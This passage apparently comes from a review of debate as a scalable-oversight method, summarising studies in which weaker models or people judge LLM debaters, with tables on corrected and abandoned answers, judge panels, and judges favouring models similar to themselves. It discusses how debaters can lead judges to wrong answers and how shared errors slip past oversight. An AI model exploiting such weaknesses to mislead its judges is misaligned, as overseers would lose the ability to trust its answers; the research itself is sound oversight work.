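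In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to nine sets of questions. In their main debates, copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat a single adviser on every set. When only the debaters had the relevant text, debate also beat a judge working alone, though not a judge that had read the text. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate offered little or no advantage over a judge working alone.

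They also let a model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. When it was the only adviser, the judge was equally likely to believe it whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second debater argued for the other answer, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often and wrong choices much less often. Whether opposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the first model is wrong. If opposition cost 5 points of accuracy on the questions the model got right and gained 30 points on the others, it would pay off only if the model was wrong more than one time in seven. (These figures are only illustrative.)

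### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after the debate. This shows which judges learned something and which already knew the answer.

The study used 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true. In one pair, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research into them and then gave up. The second statement is false but sounds plausible to someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably.

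Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Their advantage over the judges was supposed to come from knowing more and reasoning better, not from having hidden text to quote. The judges were either people without expertise or less capable models. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy. The debater and all the model judges date from 2024 or 2025.

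The table shows how many judges changed their minds, based on the percentages Carro and colleagues report. The model judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge and format | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | +16.3 points |
| People, single adviser | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 | −2.5 |
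| GPT-5.2, debate | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 | −6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 | −7.8 |

People's accuracy rose significantly (in the statistical sense) after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell slightly with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their confidence rose in both cases, but more with the single adviser.

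The debate group happened to start with more wrong answers, so it had more to correct. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be chance with groups this small. Two other groups also judged a debate on the same claim before discussing it. Across the three debate groups, 58 of 324 people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so the benefit to people is probably closer to 10 points than to 16.

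After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate. They interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

### Corrections and corruptions that cancel

Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected ten of its 16 wrong answers after debate but abandoned 11 of its 180 right ones, so its accuracy barely changed. Similarly, people with a single adviser changed 34 of 80 answers, for a net loss of two correct answers. An average change in accuracy near zero can mean either that judges ignored the debate or that it led them to correct some answers and get others wrong.

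As with the debating agents in the previous section, the net change depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If 85% of a judge's answers are right at first, it has to correct wrong answers at about 5.7 times the rate at which it abandons right ones to break even. People started with 41% of their answers right, so they would break even at a ratio of about 0.7.

This weakens the contrast in the study's title. All five models in the table corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones, and GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did. People benefited more partly because they had more errors to correct. After a debate, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 11% of their right ones. A judge that started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at those rates would lose about 4 points.

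The comparison has limits, because a person's wrong answer was often little better than a guess, while a capable model's may be harder to change. Each model also judged almost every claim twice, once with the arguments in each order, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 wrong answers could come from as few as eight claims.

### Judges that start with a false belief

Because the models began with so few errors, Carro and colleagues also introduced some. A judge's instructions stated a true or false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The table shows accuracy on the specific claims before and after.

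| Judge and format | True belief | False belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
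| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% |

GPT-5.2's average rose by one point, the net result of 32 wrong answers corrected and 28 right answers abandoned. When it started with a true general belief, it corrected 26 of its 27 wrong answers and abandoned no right ones. When it started with a false general belief, it corrected only six wrong answers and abandoned 28 of its 33 right ones. Debate therefore made its specific answers more consistent with whatever general belief it started with. Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed in the same directions, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

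One reason may be that every debate included arguments for both general beliefs. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from the belief that fitted its statement, so a judge with a false belief always heard a case that agreed with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the single adviser instead moved both groups towards 50%, as we would expect if the judge often accepted whichever side it heard.

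Debate improved the judgments of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether they started with a true or false belief, so it can correct a misled judge. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro was still wrong about 80% of the time when it started with a false belief.

These results may overstate how often models stick to their own mistakes. Judges were instructed to answer from the stated belief and to revise it only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may have been following instructions rather than weighing evidence.

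The three small open models did worse. Without any stated belief, accuracy after debate fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Much of the problem came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A developer who tested such a judge in only one order could conclude that debate works very well or does serious harm.

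### Panels of judges

A panel can outvote a mistaken judge if its other members don't share the mistake. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, giving two of them one general belief and the third the opposite belief. Half of the panels had a majority with the true belief, so we would expect an average accuracy of about 50% if the majority's starting belief decided every verdict.

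| Three-judge panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After the judges' discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion without required consensus (average judge) | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion with required consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Requiring consensus lowered accuracy by about five points during the discussion, a significant drop. The loss came from panels where most judges held the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, as they lost 20 correct majorities and corrected no wrong ones. Accuracy barely changed in panels where most judges held the false belief.

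Part of this drop may be due to the scoring. Carro and colleagues counted panels as wrong if they failed to agree, which happened in 16 of 386 cases (about 4%). The number of correct panels fell by 19, so deadlock could account for most of the loss. A developer could resolve deadlocks by falling back on a vote.

The final ten-point gap between voting and consensus also overstates how much discussion reduced accuracy. The majority was right in 53.8% of the voting panels after the debate, but in only 49.0% of the consensus panels before their discussion, so about half of the gap existed before the discussion began. Voting did better than consensus, but neither voting method was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three.

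Panels that combined five different models gained more from discussion than panels of copies of one model. With seven judges, the average judge's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion in the mixed panels, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in the panels of copies, a drop that could be due to chance. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the gain may not come entirely from mixing models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether discussion was better than a vote.

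Discussing the debate with one another did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although they became more confident. Carro and colleagues then grouped people who had judged the same debate into threes and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%.

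Weighting votes by confidence makes sense for people, since those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. It is riskier for models. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were more confident when wrong than when right, so a weighted vote would give their errors more influence.

### Judges that resemble the models they grade

In Carro and colleagues' panels, the shared errors came from instructions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied errors that models share without being told to. They measure the similarity of two models by how far their answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

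similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Observed agreement* is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. *Chance agreement* is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, chance agreement is

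0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52

If the two models' observed agreement is 0.64, their similarity is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A similarity of zero means that they agree no more often than independent models would. Unlike a correlation based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with similarity measured on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% compared with 41%).

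Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and that the models' accuracy did not fully explain this. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. This could happen without favouritism, because a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

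Their comparison of 130 models agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar errors. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Both findings are correlations, and the judges marked single answers instead of debates.

When two copies of the same model argue opposite sides, the judge resembles both equally, so a preference for familiar reasoning or style cannot favour either side, though a preference for a familiar wrong answer still can. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4, which came from the same developer as the debaters, lost the most accuracy of the five proprietary judges. They suggest that its ability may be too close to the debaters' for it to benefit from debate. Shared errors could also explain the loss, but they did not measure how similar the models' errors were.

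### Errors that neither debater can expose

Supporters of judged debate can reply that it doesn't matter if the judge shares a debater's mistake, because the opponent will point it out. This reply is strongest for deliberate falsehoods, because an opponent that is a copy of the same model has the same information as the debater and an incentive to give it to the judge.

Using copies of the same model as debaters protects well against lying but poorly against honest mistakes. Suppose each debater fails to recognise one false claim in five. If their errors are independent, the opponent will miss only a fifth of the false claims that the first debater makes by mistake. If the debaters are copies with identical knowledge, the opponent will miss all of them.

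Assigning debaters opposite answers helps somewhat even when the model itself would choose the wrong one. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one debater argued for a wrong answer that the model would have chosen, and the judge resisted it better when a second debater argued for the other answer. The assignment makes one debater look for arguments for the right answer, whether or not the model believes it, but the search may fail. Carro and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that, without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

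Assigning sides doesn't protect against a false premise that both cases depend on. Suppose both debaters in the evacuation task have read an outdated report that the trails to North Hill are clear. One argues for evacuating there on foot, and the other argues that East Town has better shelter. Neither has a reason to question the trails, and the judge may take their silence as confirmation. Checking quotes wouldn't help, because the report does contain the claim.

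The existing experiments provide little evidence about this kind of error. Khan and colleagues' debaters could read the story, and Carro and colleagues think the facts behind their true statements were probably in the models' training data. Every question also offered the judge one right answer. If the debaters in the evacuation task argued for West City and East Town, each could correctly explain why the other's route was unsafe, but the judge would have no right answer to choose.
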